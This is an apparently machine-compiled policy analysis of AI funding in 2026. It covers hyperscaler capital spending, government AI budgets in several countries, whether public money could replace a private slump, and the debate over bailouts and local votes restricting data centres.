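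Fund managers became more worried about AI spending in the autumn of 2026. Bank of America surveyed them between 6 and 12 November, and EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) reports that 52% expected at least one hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres) to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, while 38% thought companies were investing too much in AI. Only 16% wanted companies to raise their capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share who named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy rose from 23% in October to 34%.

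These figures are shares of respondents, so the 52% is not the probability of a cut. Even if one company cut its spending, total spending could keep growing.

Financial analysts expect the total to grow. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1–1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that analysts consistently underestimated spending up to the end of 2025. But a consensus forecast describes a central case, so analysts could all expect growth and still think a collapse quite possible.

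The same is true of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports its forecast that private AI investment will reach $260 billion by 2030, twice the 2024 level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. Some panellists nevertheless attributed the building boom to a bubble.

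In December 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a far higher estimate from economists at Cambridge and London Business School, who used a language model to score 170 years of articles in The Economist for signs of speculation. Their index put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%, against 94% before the dot-com crash. They acknowledge that journalists often warn of bubbles that never burst. The estimate also covers only whether a bubble existed, not how far spending would fall afterwards or whether governments would replace any of it.

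## How much of today's AI money comes from governments

Governments outside China supply very little of the money now going into AI. Four American companies expect capital expenditure of more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. The American government spent about $6 billion on AI in 2024, the latest year with a full count. If private funders halved their spending, the extra money governments have promised would fill less than a tenth of the gap. University research is an exception because governments already pay for most of it.

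### Capital expenditure in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) tracks what the companies have told investors to expect for the whole year.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, early in the year ($ billion) | Forecast in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
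| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, and its figure for 2026 also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's cloud unit accounted for about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the third quarter. But the total leaves out Oracle, the smaller data-centre companies and some of the buildings the four companies rent. Meta, for instance, will lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and has agreed to fund only a fifth of that.

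Spending forecasts mostly rose during the year. In July Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its forecast from $180–190 billion, well above what analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late, but its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon, Google and others expect to spend more again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely.

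Contracts would slow any cut in spending. At the end of September, Google had committed to future purchases worth $924 billion and had signed leases and similar obligations worth another $152 billion that had not yet begun. These sums cover several years, but they would make it hard for Google to halve its spending quickly. However, the companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The more the companies borrow, the more their plans depend on lenders' confidence.

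### The fall in private investment from 2021 to 2023

Investors also put money directly into AI companies. Figures for this usually come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Its private investment series counts venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A wider series adds takeovers, minority stakes and public share offerings. The last column below comes from the same report's running total of federal grants, contracts and research agreements.

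| Year | Private AI investment, worldwide ($ billion) | All corporate AI investment, worldwide ($ billion) | US federal spending on AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 | 5.9 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 | Not available |

Private investment fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, and the wider total fell by 44%. American consumer prices rose by about 12% over the same period, so the wider total roughly halved in real terms, a fall as large as the strict test for a winter requires.

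The slump was too short to be an AI winter, since by 2024 the wider total had recovered to about 60% of its 2021 level in real terms. About three-quarters of the fall came from takeovers, minority stakes and share offerings, where much of the money goes to existing owners rather than to new research. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which hurt all technology investment. Belief in AI was growing at the time, as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

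The episode is also a small test of whether public money replaces lost private investment. Annual federal spending on AI doubled between 2021 and 2023, but the increase of $2.4 billion was about 6% of the $41 billion fall in private investment worldwide. The increase probably wasn't a response to the slump, because federal spending had been growing for years before it and kept growing afterward.

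The AI Index is less reliable on capital expenditure, for which the companies' own forecasts are a safer source. It reports that Google spent more than $150 billion in 2025, but Alphabet's forecast that October was $91–93 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025).

### What governments have spent and promised

Governments' headline figures often combine money they have spent with money they hope others will spend. The table separates the two as far as possible. Some entries overlap, and several cover chips or other technologies as well as AI.

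| Place | Programme | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal AI grants, contracts and research agreements | $5.9 billion in 2024 | Spent |
| United States | Subsidies for chip factories under the 2022 CHIPS Act | $39 billion over several years | Enacted |
| United States | The Pentagon's own AI infrastructure | $4.2 billion for fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| United States | AI at the Energy Department | $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 | Requested |
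| United States | AI in science | $5 billion | Announced |
| United States | Stargate | $100–500 billion by 2029 | Private, endorsed by the president |
| China | All government AI investment | About $56 billion in 2025 | Estimated spending |
| China | National venture fund for AI and other technologies | $138 billion over 20 years | Announced, partly private |
| European Union | InvestAI | €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" | Announced, about three-quarters private |
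| Europe, including Britain | Government AI contracts | $1.25 billion in 2024 | Committed |
| Saudi Arabia | Data centres planned by Humain and Amazon | $5 billion | Announced, partly private |
| South Korea | Government AI budget | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026 | Proposed |
| Japan | AI and chips | 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) to fiscal 2030 | Announced |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years | Approved by the cabinet |
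| Britain | AI action plan | £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) over about four years | Budgeted |

### The American government

Most federal AI money goes to research grants. They made up $5.1 billion of the 2024 total, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the health department each awarded about 40% of them, according to Stanford HAI. The Defense Department accounted for 74% of the remaining $810 million, or about $600 million. That figure probably understates military spending on AI, because public records leave out classified programmes and may miss AI inside larger weapons contracts.

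Estimates of federal AI spending depend heavily on how AI is defined. Stanford HAI's percentages imply that the NSF gave out about $1.9 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, but the NSF counts $636 million of AI funding in its own budget documents for that fiscal year, a third as much. An estimate of total federal AI spending could therefore be wrong by several billion dollars, but even triple the estimate would be tiny compared with the companies' capital expenditure.

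The Trump administration has asked for more money for AI hardware. Its request for fiscal 2027 includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department, partly to support seven supercomputers (Government Executive, 2026). The $4.2 billion it requested for the Pentagon would fund a new programme, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The administration put all $4.2 billion into reconciliation, a procedure outside the yearly spending bills, so the Pentagon would get none of it unless Congress passed a separate law.

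The Genesis Mission is an example of a strategy whose ambitions exceed its funding. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and his administration compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. Scientific American reported that in January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science, but that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The Energy Department has since offered $293 million for work on a set of scientific challenges. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* contrasts that sum with the cuts proposed elsewhere. The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, has said it "will need a lot more" to meet the mission's targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists'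 *Gil on the Hill*.

Stargate, by contrast, involves a very large sum but hardly any federal money. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX launched it at the White House in January 2025. The president's endorsement may have helped with permits and publicity, but it put no public money at risk. The only government with a financial interest in the venture is Abu Dhabi's, which backs the investment company MGX.

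### China's missing money

According to the AI Index, China received $12.4 billion of private AI investment in 2025, or 3.6% of the world total, while the United States received $285.9 billion, or 83%. Private investment alone understates China's national effort in AI.

The series leaves out most of what the Chinese state invests. National and local governments have set up "guidance funds", which are supposed to earn a return while steering capital towards industries the government favours. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, out of $912 billion invested in all industries. The AI Index counts only $132 billion of private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025, so it may well leave out more money than it includes.

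Bego estimates Chinese government investment for 2025 at $56 billion. Adding that sum to both China's total and the world's would raise China's share from 3.6% to about 17%. This gives only a rough idea of the yearly effect, and the comparison is unfair because the $56 billion covers more than investment in companies and the calculation leaves out other governments' money.

Government spending is also easy to overcount. Guidance funds raise some of their capital from banks and companies, so adding a fund's full size to private investment can count the same money twice. The $138 billion venture fund that Beijing announced in March 2025 is meant to draw on local governments and private investors over 20 years, an average of about $7 billion a year from all sources.

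China's strategy documents do not show how much of the country's AI money comes from government. The AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and industries should use AI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes AI Plus a national priority. Neither sets a total budget for AI, and provinces and cities decide much of the spending.

Guidance funds are probably less dependable in a slump than an ordinary research budget. Their managers are expected to make a profit as well as serve the state's priorities, so heavy losses would give them a reason to pull back. The third Big Fund for semiconductors is some evidence that Beijing would persist, but as noted earlier, that fund's supporters could point to successes.

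### Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for investment in AI. About €150 billion was to come from companies and investors, and about €50 billion from public sources. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training AI models. The public share is substantial, but the plan works only if private partners provide the rest, and they would be hard to find in an AI slump.

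European governments' actual contracts are much smaller. Britain committed $454 million in 2024 and Germany $207 million. These figures omit grants, and for many long-term deals they count the maximum a government might pay, so they can't be compared directly with the American total.

The Gulf states invest mainly through companies they own or back. Humain, Amazon's partner in the $5 billion project, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Money spent this way may not appear in any government AI budget, and some of it may be counted as private investment. Public and private money are therefore hardest to tell apart in China and the Gulf, where state funding probably matters most.

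In South Korea and Japan, the state may already be the larger funder. The AI Index records only $1.8 billion of private AI investment in South Korea in 2025, about a quarter of what the government proposed to spend in 2026. It records $1.1 billion for Japan, where the public plan averages roughly $9 billion a year, though this includes guarantees as well as subsidies and much of it is for chips. The private figures exclude large companies' own capital expenditure, so the comparison overstates the governments' share. India and Britain are more like the United States. Private investors put $4.1 billion into Indian AI companies and $5.9 billion into British ones in 2025, far more than either government commits per year.

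Governments have also been building large AI supercomputers, either alone or with private partners. According to the AI Index, China had 85 of these state-owned or shared machines by 2025, Europe and Central Asia had 44, up from three in 2018, and North America had 41. But these counts don't measure the machines' size, and private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

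Many national AI projects depend on the same few American companies. OpenAI has extended Stargate through partnerships in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Britain, South Korea, India and Norway. Nvidia builds what it calls AI factories with local telephone companies. If those firms ran short of money, national strategies would also suffer, at the same time as governments were expected to make up for private losses.

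### Filling a gap of half a trillion dollars

If the four companies' capital expenditure and private AI investment both halved, the yearly gap would be about $537 billion. The midpoint of the companies' forecasts for 2026 is $730 billion, and private AI investment in 2025, the last full year, was $345 billion, for a total of $1,075 billion.

This counts some money twice. An AI developer raises money from investors and uses it to rent computers from a cloud company, which then spends the rent on more data centres. Counting only capital expenditure would reduce the gap to $365 billion. The larger figure is still useful because the totals leave out Oracle, Chinese technology companies' own spending and many smaller firms.

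Only additional government money can fill the gap left by private funders, because existing government spending was there before they left. The table spreads the main promises over the years they cover, assuming five years for the chip subsidies and the public part of InvestAI.

| Promise | Yearly amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Pentagon and Energy Department requests | 5.4 |
| American chip subsidies | 7.8 |
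| Public part of InvestAI | 11.5 |
| Japan's plan for AI and chips | 9.3 |
| South Korea's AI budget | 7.0 |
| China's venture fund | 6.9 |
| India and Britain | 0.9 |
| Total | 48.8 |

That would fill about 9% of the $537 billion gap, or 13% of the smaller one. Both percentages are generous because Japan, South Korea and the United States are already spending some of this money, Congress may refuse the American requests, and chip subsidies often pay for chips unrelated to AI.

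Most of the gap would also fall on the United States. The four companies are all American, and American firms received 83% of private investment, so American companies would account for about $508 billion of the lost money. The American promises in the table come to $13 billion, less than 3% of that. To replace the whole amount, the federal government would have to spend roughly 7% of its budget on AI, compared with 4.4% on NASA at the peak of Apollo. Because it can borrow in dollars, it could raise the money, as it has in wars and in the pandemic, but nothing in its present AI budgets suggests that it plans to.

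Governments could prevent a winter without replacing all the lost private funding, because the strict test requires total funding to fall by half. The American total for 2024, the European contracts and the estimate for China add up to about $63 billion a year in measured public spending. That is between 5% and 6% of the combined public and private total of $1,138 billion. If governments held their spending steady while private funding halved, the total would fall by 47%, just short of the threshold. Private funding would have to fall by about 53% for the total to halve.

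The table gives the public money that would keep the total at exactly half its present level after larger falls.

| Fall in private funding | Private money left ($ billion) | Public money needed ($ billion) | Increase over present public spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 537 | 32 | None |
| 60% | 430 | 139 | 76 |
| 70% | 322 | 247 | 183 |
| 80% | 215 | 354 | 291 |

With no public money, total AI funding would halve if private funding fell by 50%. With present public spending, private funding would have to fall by 53%, and if governments added the whole $49 billion they have promised, by about 57%. State AI strategies could therefore keep a borderline slump from becoming a winter, but they would hardly affect a severe one.

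Even this modest protection depends heavily on China, whose estimated $56 billion is almost nine-tenths of the public total. If the true figure were $20 billion, governments would supply only 2–3% of the world's AI money. Chinese spending is also unlikely to make up for lost American spending, because it would keep the world total up without helping a bankrupt company in California.

Guarantees and emergency loans could give public money a larger effect than these sums suggest, depending on how willing governments are to rescue AI companies. Cheaper computing would also help. Meta expects to improve the cost efficiency of its Muse AI more than tenfold within a year. If such gains became common, half the money could still pay for more AI than companies run today.

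Machines already installed would also keep running for a while if capital expenditure fell. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. A short slump would therefore do less harm to users and researchers than one might expect from the spending figures, but after several years somebody would have to pay for replacements.

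### University and basic research

American universities, by contrast, get about 55% of their research funding from the federal government and only about 6% from companies, according to the NSF's yearly survey of research spending. If AI research follows the same pattern, about $5 billion in federal AI grants would correspond to some $550 million from companies. If companies halved their contribution, universities would lose about $275 million a year. The $293 million for the Genesis Mission's challenges would cover that loss for one year, as would an increase of less than 6% in federal grants.

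This calculation is rough. Some federal grants go to hospitals and other institutions, and companies may pay for a larger share of AI research than of history or biology. Universities also benefit from free software, donated computing time and jobs for their graduates. But even if companies' true share were three times as large, the government could replace half of it for less than $1 billion a year. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital, by contrast, cannot replace public investment in basic research.

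The larger danger for universities, then, is a government cut. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would reduce the NSF's budget by 54.7%, the Energy Department's Office of Science by 15% and the Defense Department's basic research by 9%, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The White House said the budget would maintain AI research "at key agencies", but Scientific American reported that the NSF's funding for basic AI research would fall by 32%, while the defence and energy departments would get more for applied work. The NSF cut would remove between $0.2 billion and $0.6 billion a year, depending on whether the NSF's or Stanford HAI's count of the agency's AI funding is used. That could harm university AI research as much as losing half its company funding.

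The administration wanted to shift money in a similar direction a year earlier. Its NSF request for fiscal 2026 put total AI funding 3% above the 2024 level, but the share for the computer science directorate, which supports much of the work on new methods, was 17% lower, while biology and the earth sciences got more. The Energy Department's request for 2027 proposes more research funding for only one of its science divisions, fusion, according to the American Institute of Physics. These choices fit a government that is more interested in using AI widely than in finding what might replace today's methods. DARPA also emphasized applications in the 1970s, which may have left the field short of ideas later.

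Congress has so far protected the research budgets. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The NSF's research money fell by 3% from the year before, while the Defense Department's rose by 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. For 2027 the administration asked for about $4.0 billion, almost the same as the request Congress had rejected. Congress's decisions suggest that legislators value research funding in general. It is not clear that rivalry over AI influenced them much, because they also restored money for medicine and space.

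Public money could keep university AI research going through a winter, much as civilian agencies kept federal funding for basic AI research roughly level in 1988 when DARPA cut its share. But it would not pay for experiments on the scale of those at the leading companies. OpenAI alone spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Stanford HAI. About half of that, roughly $8 billion, was for research and development, which is nearly as much as the NSF's budget for all sciences. That $8 billion is also only about 0.1% of federal spending, so a government that wanted to keep one frontier research programme running could afford to, even if the industry collapsed.

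## Whether governments would rescue AI companies, and how they restrain them

Government AI budgets are too small to replace private money in a deep slump, but in a crisis governments often lend and spend far more than they budgeted. If AI companies began to fail, the American government would probably protect some military suppliers, and it might step in more widely if the losses threatened banks and pension funds. It is much less likely to keep the whole industry spending at today's rate. Governments can also cause a downturn by blocking data centres, restricting trade or banning some kinds of AI.

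### What a rescue would save

A government rescue can keep a company operating without protecting its shareholders. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury put in about $50 billion and received 61% of the new company that took over the business. Most of the factories kept running, but the old shareholders lost almost everything.

A government could let an AI company fail but continue its research by hiring its scientists. If it rescued the company instead, managers might still close the laboratory to save cash. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) expects the largest technology companies to halt construction and pause research spending even in a bust that hardly affects the rest of the economy. A rescue that mainly repaid these companies' lenders would do little to prevent an AI winter because it would not fund new work.

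### Defence contracts

The Pentagon could offer contracts to AI companies that had lost their commercial customers, and retired general Jack Shanahan thought many of them could be tempted. His successor at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, Michael Groen, told Breaking Defense that he doubted AI was in a bubble and expected an ordinary shake-out of weaker suppliers. The experts agreed that the Pentagon would have to move fast to sign companies before they closed and hire their staff before other employers did. Shanahan thought Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's purchasing reforms would help, but said the department still had to prove it could go beyond pilot projects.

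Joshua Wallin of the think tank CNAS saw a weakness in this kind of rescue, because most AI businesses can't afford to train their own large models and depend on a few leading developers. If one of those developers failed, a contract with a smaller business that relied on its model would be worth little. Wallin also doubted that the Pentagon would get much cheap technology from failed companies, since AI software and hardware soon become obsolete without upgrades. He thought the people would be the most valuable thing to save. Defence contracts could therefore keep useful teams together even as many of their former employers closed.

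### Loans and guarantees

A loan guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower can't. It lowers the borrower's interest rate at once and usually costs the government little until the borrower defaults. By November 2026 some data-centre borrowers were paying more than 10% interest, according to *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. If a guarantee cut the rate on a $10 billion loan from 11% to 6%, the borrower would save $500 million a year.

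The government's expected loss on loan guarantees depends on how many borrowers default and how much it recovers from them. If 20% of borrowers default and it recovers 40% of what they owe, it loses 12% of the sum it guaranteed. On those assumptions, guaranteeing $365 billion, half of the four largest spenders' capital expenditure for 2026, would have an expected cost of about $44 billion. A guarantee can therefore support much more investment than a grant of the same cost.

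Losses would be heavier in a slump caused by disappointment with AI, because lenders would be seizing chips and buildings that nobody wanted. If half the borrowers defaulted and the government recovered only 20%, the same guarantee would cost $146 billion. Cheap credit also doesn't create customers, so Amazon would have little reason to build a data centre it didn't expect to fill, however low the interest rate. Guarantees are well suited to a panic in which lenders become afraid to lend while demand for AI is still strong, but poorly suited to a winter.

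Government loans already help the AI industry indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

Another indirect form of support would begin only after a crash. Private equity firms that finance AI projects often own life insurers, which hold some of the loans. If such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders' claims, as Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*. These guarantees would protect households and might make insurers more willing to lend before a crash, but they would not pay for any new AI.

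### Equity stakes

A government that buys new shares gives the company cash. The company gains little if the government accepts existing shares as a gift, or takes shares in return for money it had already promised. The American government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel was mostly of the latter kind. In August 2025 the government took the shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded but not yet fully paid.

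A government stake in an AI company could make a later rescue more likely, even if it brings in no new money. The government would share the company's losses and officials would have to explain them to voters, so they might favour the company with contracts or lenient rules. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, though most would accept that if the alternative was bankruptcy.

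### Public takeover of idle data centres

Ramzanali proposes that after a crash Congress turn unwanted data centres into a public cloud, a government-owned computing service. He also wants Congress to pay for public-purpose AI research that companies had stopped funding. This plan would do the most for research and the least for shareholders, who would get only depressed market prices for their buildings and chips.

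The purchase price might be low, but running a data centre would be expensive. One that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $526 million a year, equal to most of what the National Science Foundation counts as its yearly AI funding. The government would also have to replace the servers after about six years. A public cloud could give university researchers far more computing than they have now, but it would need a permanent budget.

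| Form of rescue | Shareholders | Companies | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | Some benefit | Saves suppliers the military wants | Mainly military uses |
| Loans and guarantees | Benefit if the company recovers; lenders benefit most | Can prevent bankruptcy | Only if managers keep paying for it |
| Purchase of new shares | Lose part of their ownership | Provides cash | Only if managers keep paying for it |
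| Transfer of existing shares | Lose part of their ownership | Provides no cash | No direct benefit |
| Takeover of idle data centres | Receive a low sale price | Mostly not saved | Cheap computing for public researchers |

### What American officials have said

The public argument over a bailout began on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. Within hours she withdrew the word and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. But the company had written to the White House in October asking for wider tax credits, and for grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers that supply the AI industry. The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* cites the remark and the requests as signs that the industry wants a rescue.

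David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the United States had at least five leading developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good reason not to rescue a single company, but it doesn't apply if they all lose funding together. Later that month Sacks noted that AI investment was producing about half of American economic growth, so a reversal could cause a recession. He added that "we can't afford to go backwards". He wasn't proposing a bailout, but a future government could use the same reasoning to justify one. By August 2026 he had left his post.

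In June 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Washington might become a shareholder. According to The People United, OpenAI offered the government a stake worth billions of dollars, and Trump called taking such stakes "a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, also supports public stakes. People can favour stakes because they want a share of AI's profits or more control over it, so they don't necessarily support a rescue. By 1 November, though, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) discussed stakes and bailouts together, and objected that stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

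Officials played down the danger as technology shares fell in the autumn. On 21 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). On 2 November, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told CNBC that the industry had plenty of cash. He acknowledged that some companies had large debts, but said that richer companies already held their shares and loans and could step in if the indebted ones got into trouble, though he didn't expect this to be necessary (东方财富网, 2026, *哈塞特反驳AI融资担忧 称该行业不存在被全面抛售的风险*).

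The private rescue Hassett described could well work for one failing company, but it seems less likely to work for the whole industry because the probable rescuers are exposed to the same losses. Ramzanali explains that chipmakers and cloud companies have invested in AI developers that use the money to buy their products. If OpenAI ran into difficulty, its suppliers would lose orders just as their shares in it lost value. Borrowing has also grown quickly. 东方财富网 reports that companies were expected to issue more than $600 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, about ten times as much as in 2024, and that banks were finding it harder to pass the risk on to insurers and other investors.

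Hassett returned to the subject on 29 November, telling CBS that the situation was very different from the dot-com bubble because today's companies make a great deal of money. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特朗普经济顾问反驳“AI泡沫论”* (2026) compared this with the companies' accounts. Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, but it made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, lost $709 million in the third quarter alone. Hassett's description fits Microsoft or Google much better than the companies most likely to need help. He also co-wrote *Dow 36,000*, an optimistic book published in 1999 during the dot-com boom.

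Bessent and Hassett were saying that a crisis is unlikely, which leaves open what they would do in one. Officials have good reason to sound calm, since talk of a rescue plan could frighten investors. In July 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to support the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, suggesting he might never need to use it. The government took control of both in September. That month the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion fund for the banks, then approved it four days later. Sacks's refusal is therefore weak evidence about what the government would do if an AI crash spread through the financial system.

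### Rivalry as a reason for a rescue

The strategic argument for a rescue rests on the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive and permanent advantage. If so, letting the leading American developers collapse while their Chinese rivals carried on could be a historic mistake. The American companies would then be what Bego calls "too big to fail" for geostrategic reasons, even if their failure did little harm to the wider economy.

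This argument supports saving the people, models and computers that matter to national power much more strongly than it supports saving shareholders or finishing every planned data centre. Bankruptcy does not destroy computers, and another American company could buy them. The government would have better grounds to intervene if a foreign rival was trying to buy the technology, or if research teams were breaking up before a buyer appeared.

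Some people in the industry have other reasons to expect the state to take on its risks. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI developers' only way to deal with their legal liability was to ask the government to "nationalise us, please". Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, compares data-centre debt to Fannie Mae's and also thinks Washington will end up bearing the risk. The comparison is apt in that investors lent cheaply to Fannie Mae for years because they assumed, correctly, that the government would stand behind it. But officials had encouraged that belief by giving the company a special legal status, which no AI company has.

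### The case against a bailout

Ramzanali thinks Congress should refuse to bail out AI companies, related technology companies and the financial firms that suffer with them. He would help workers instead, through longer unemployment insurance and a public jobs programme. If the government did give companies financial relief, he would require something of matching public value in return, such as shares. He also wants Congress to prepare now. After the 2008 crisis it wrote its main financial reform in a hurry, and the largest American banks are now bigger than they were before.

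His own account of how a crash might spread suggests that refusing a rescue would be difficult. Pension funds, life insurers and retirement savers provide much of the money behind private loans to data centres. Heavy losses could lead banks to lend less to companies outside AI. Congress could try to protect savers while letting AI companies fail, much as regulators protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but not its shareholders in 2023. This would be harder across several kinds of lender at once, especially where outsiders can't see who holds the debt.

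Other opponents want politicians to commit in advance to refusing a bailout. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for public money. The Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asks Democrats to reject a bailout under any circumstances. Some on the right also oppose bailouts. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, recalls that the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party, the conservative movement against government spending.

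Opposition on both sides would make a large rescue hard to pass in Congress, where a new Democratic majority will take its seats in January 2027. That opposition would be less of an obstacle to smaller measures. The Defense Production Act, for example, already lets a president use purchases and loans to support industries needed for national defence, within the money Congress provides.

The government can also help companies without paying them. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout uses cash or guarantees, while a covert one uses looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They put three recent measures in the second group:

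- In the summer of 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data-centre debt from important rules, which makes the debt easier to package and sell.
- In November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- The Senate passed a bill the same month, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, that would make it easier to build data centres and energy projects. It then went to the House.

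Raskin (2026), in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*, also calls the bill the start of a bailout and objects that it would remove laws requiring public input. "Bailout" is a stretch, however, for a measure that speeds up construction. Faster permits help when companies want to build more than regulators allow, but they would not help a company that had run out of customers. They could also deepen a later slump by encouraging companies to build too much. The exemption for data-centre debt could do more harm, since it may spread losses to more investors and so increase the pressure for an overt rescue.

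### Allison's warning

In August 2026 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in Foreign Policy that the United States is betting its economy and security on AI, and that this makes failure more damaging. He thinks a crash could do more economic damage than those of 2000 or 2008, and perhaps as much as the crash of 1929. He also thinks it could disrupt American defence plans and weaken the world's confidence in American power. 虎嗅网's *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of his essay.

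Allison's argument implies that the more a country depends on AI, the more reason its government has to prevent a collapse, but the less money it would have to do so. The federal deficit is close to 6% of national output, interest payments already exceed the defence budget, and Allison says that Bessent and other officials are counting on AI to produce the growth that would ease the burden. If that growth didn't come, tax revenue would fall short just as companies were asking for help. The United States could still borrow, but lenders might charge higher interest.

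Allison also weakens the claim that rivalry requires spending on the present scale. He reports that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest AI companies, spent about a tenth as much on AI in 2025 as the largest American technology companies, yet produced models that could compete with theirs. After a crash, an American president could conclude from China's example that a much cheaper programme was enough to keep up.

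### The votes against data centres

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). They took the restrictive side in all but one. The measures ranged from bans and limits on electricity use to advisory questions, which only ask for voters' opinions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

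| Place | What voters decided |
|---|---|
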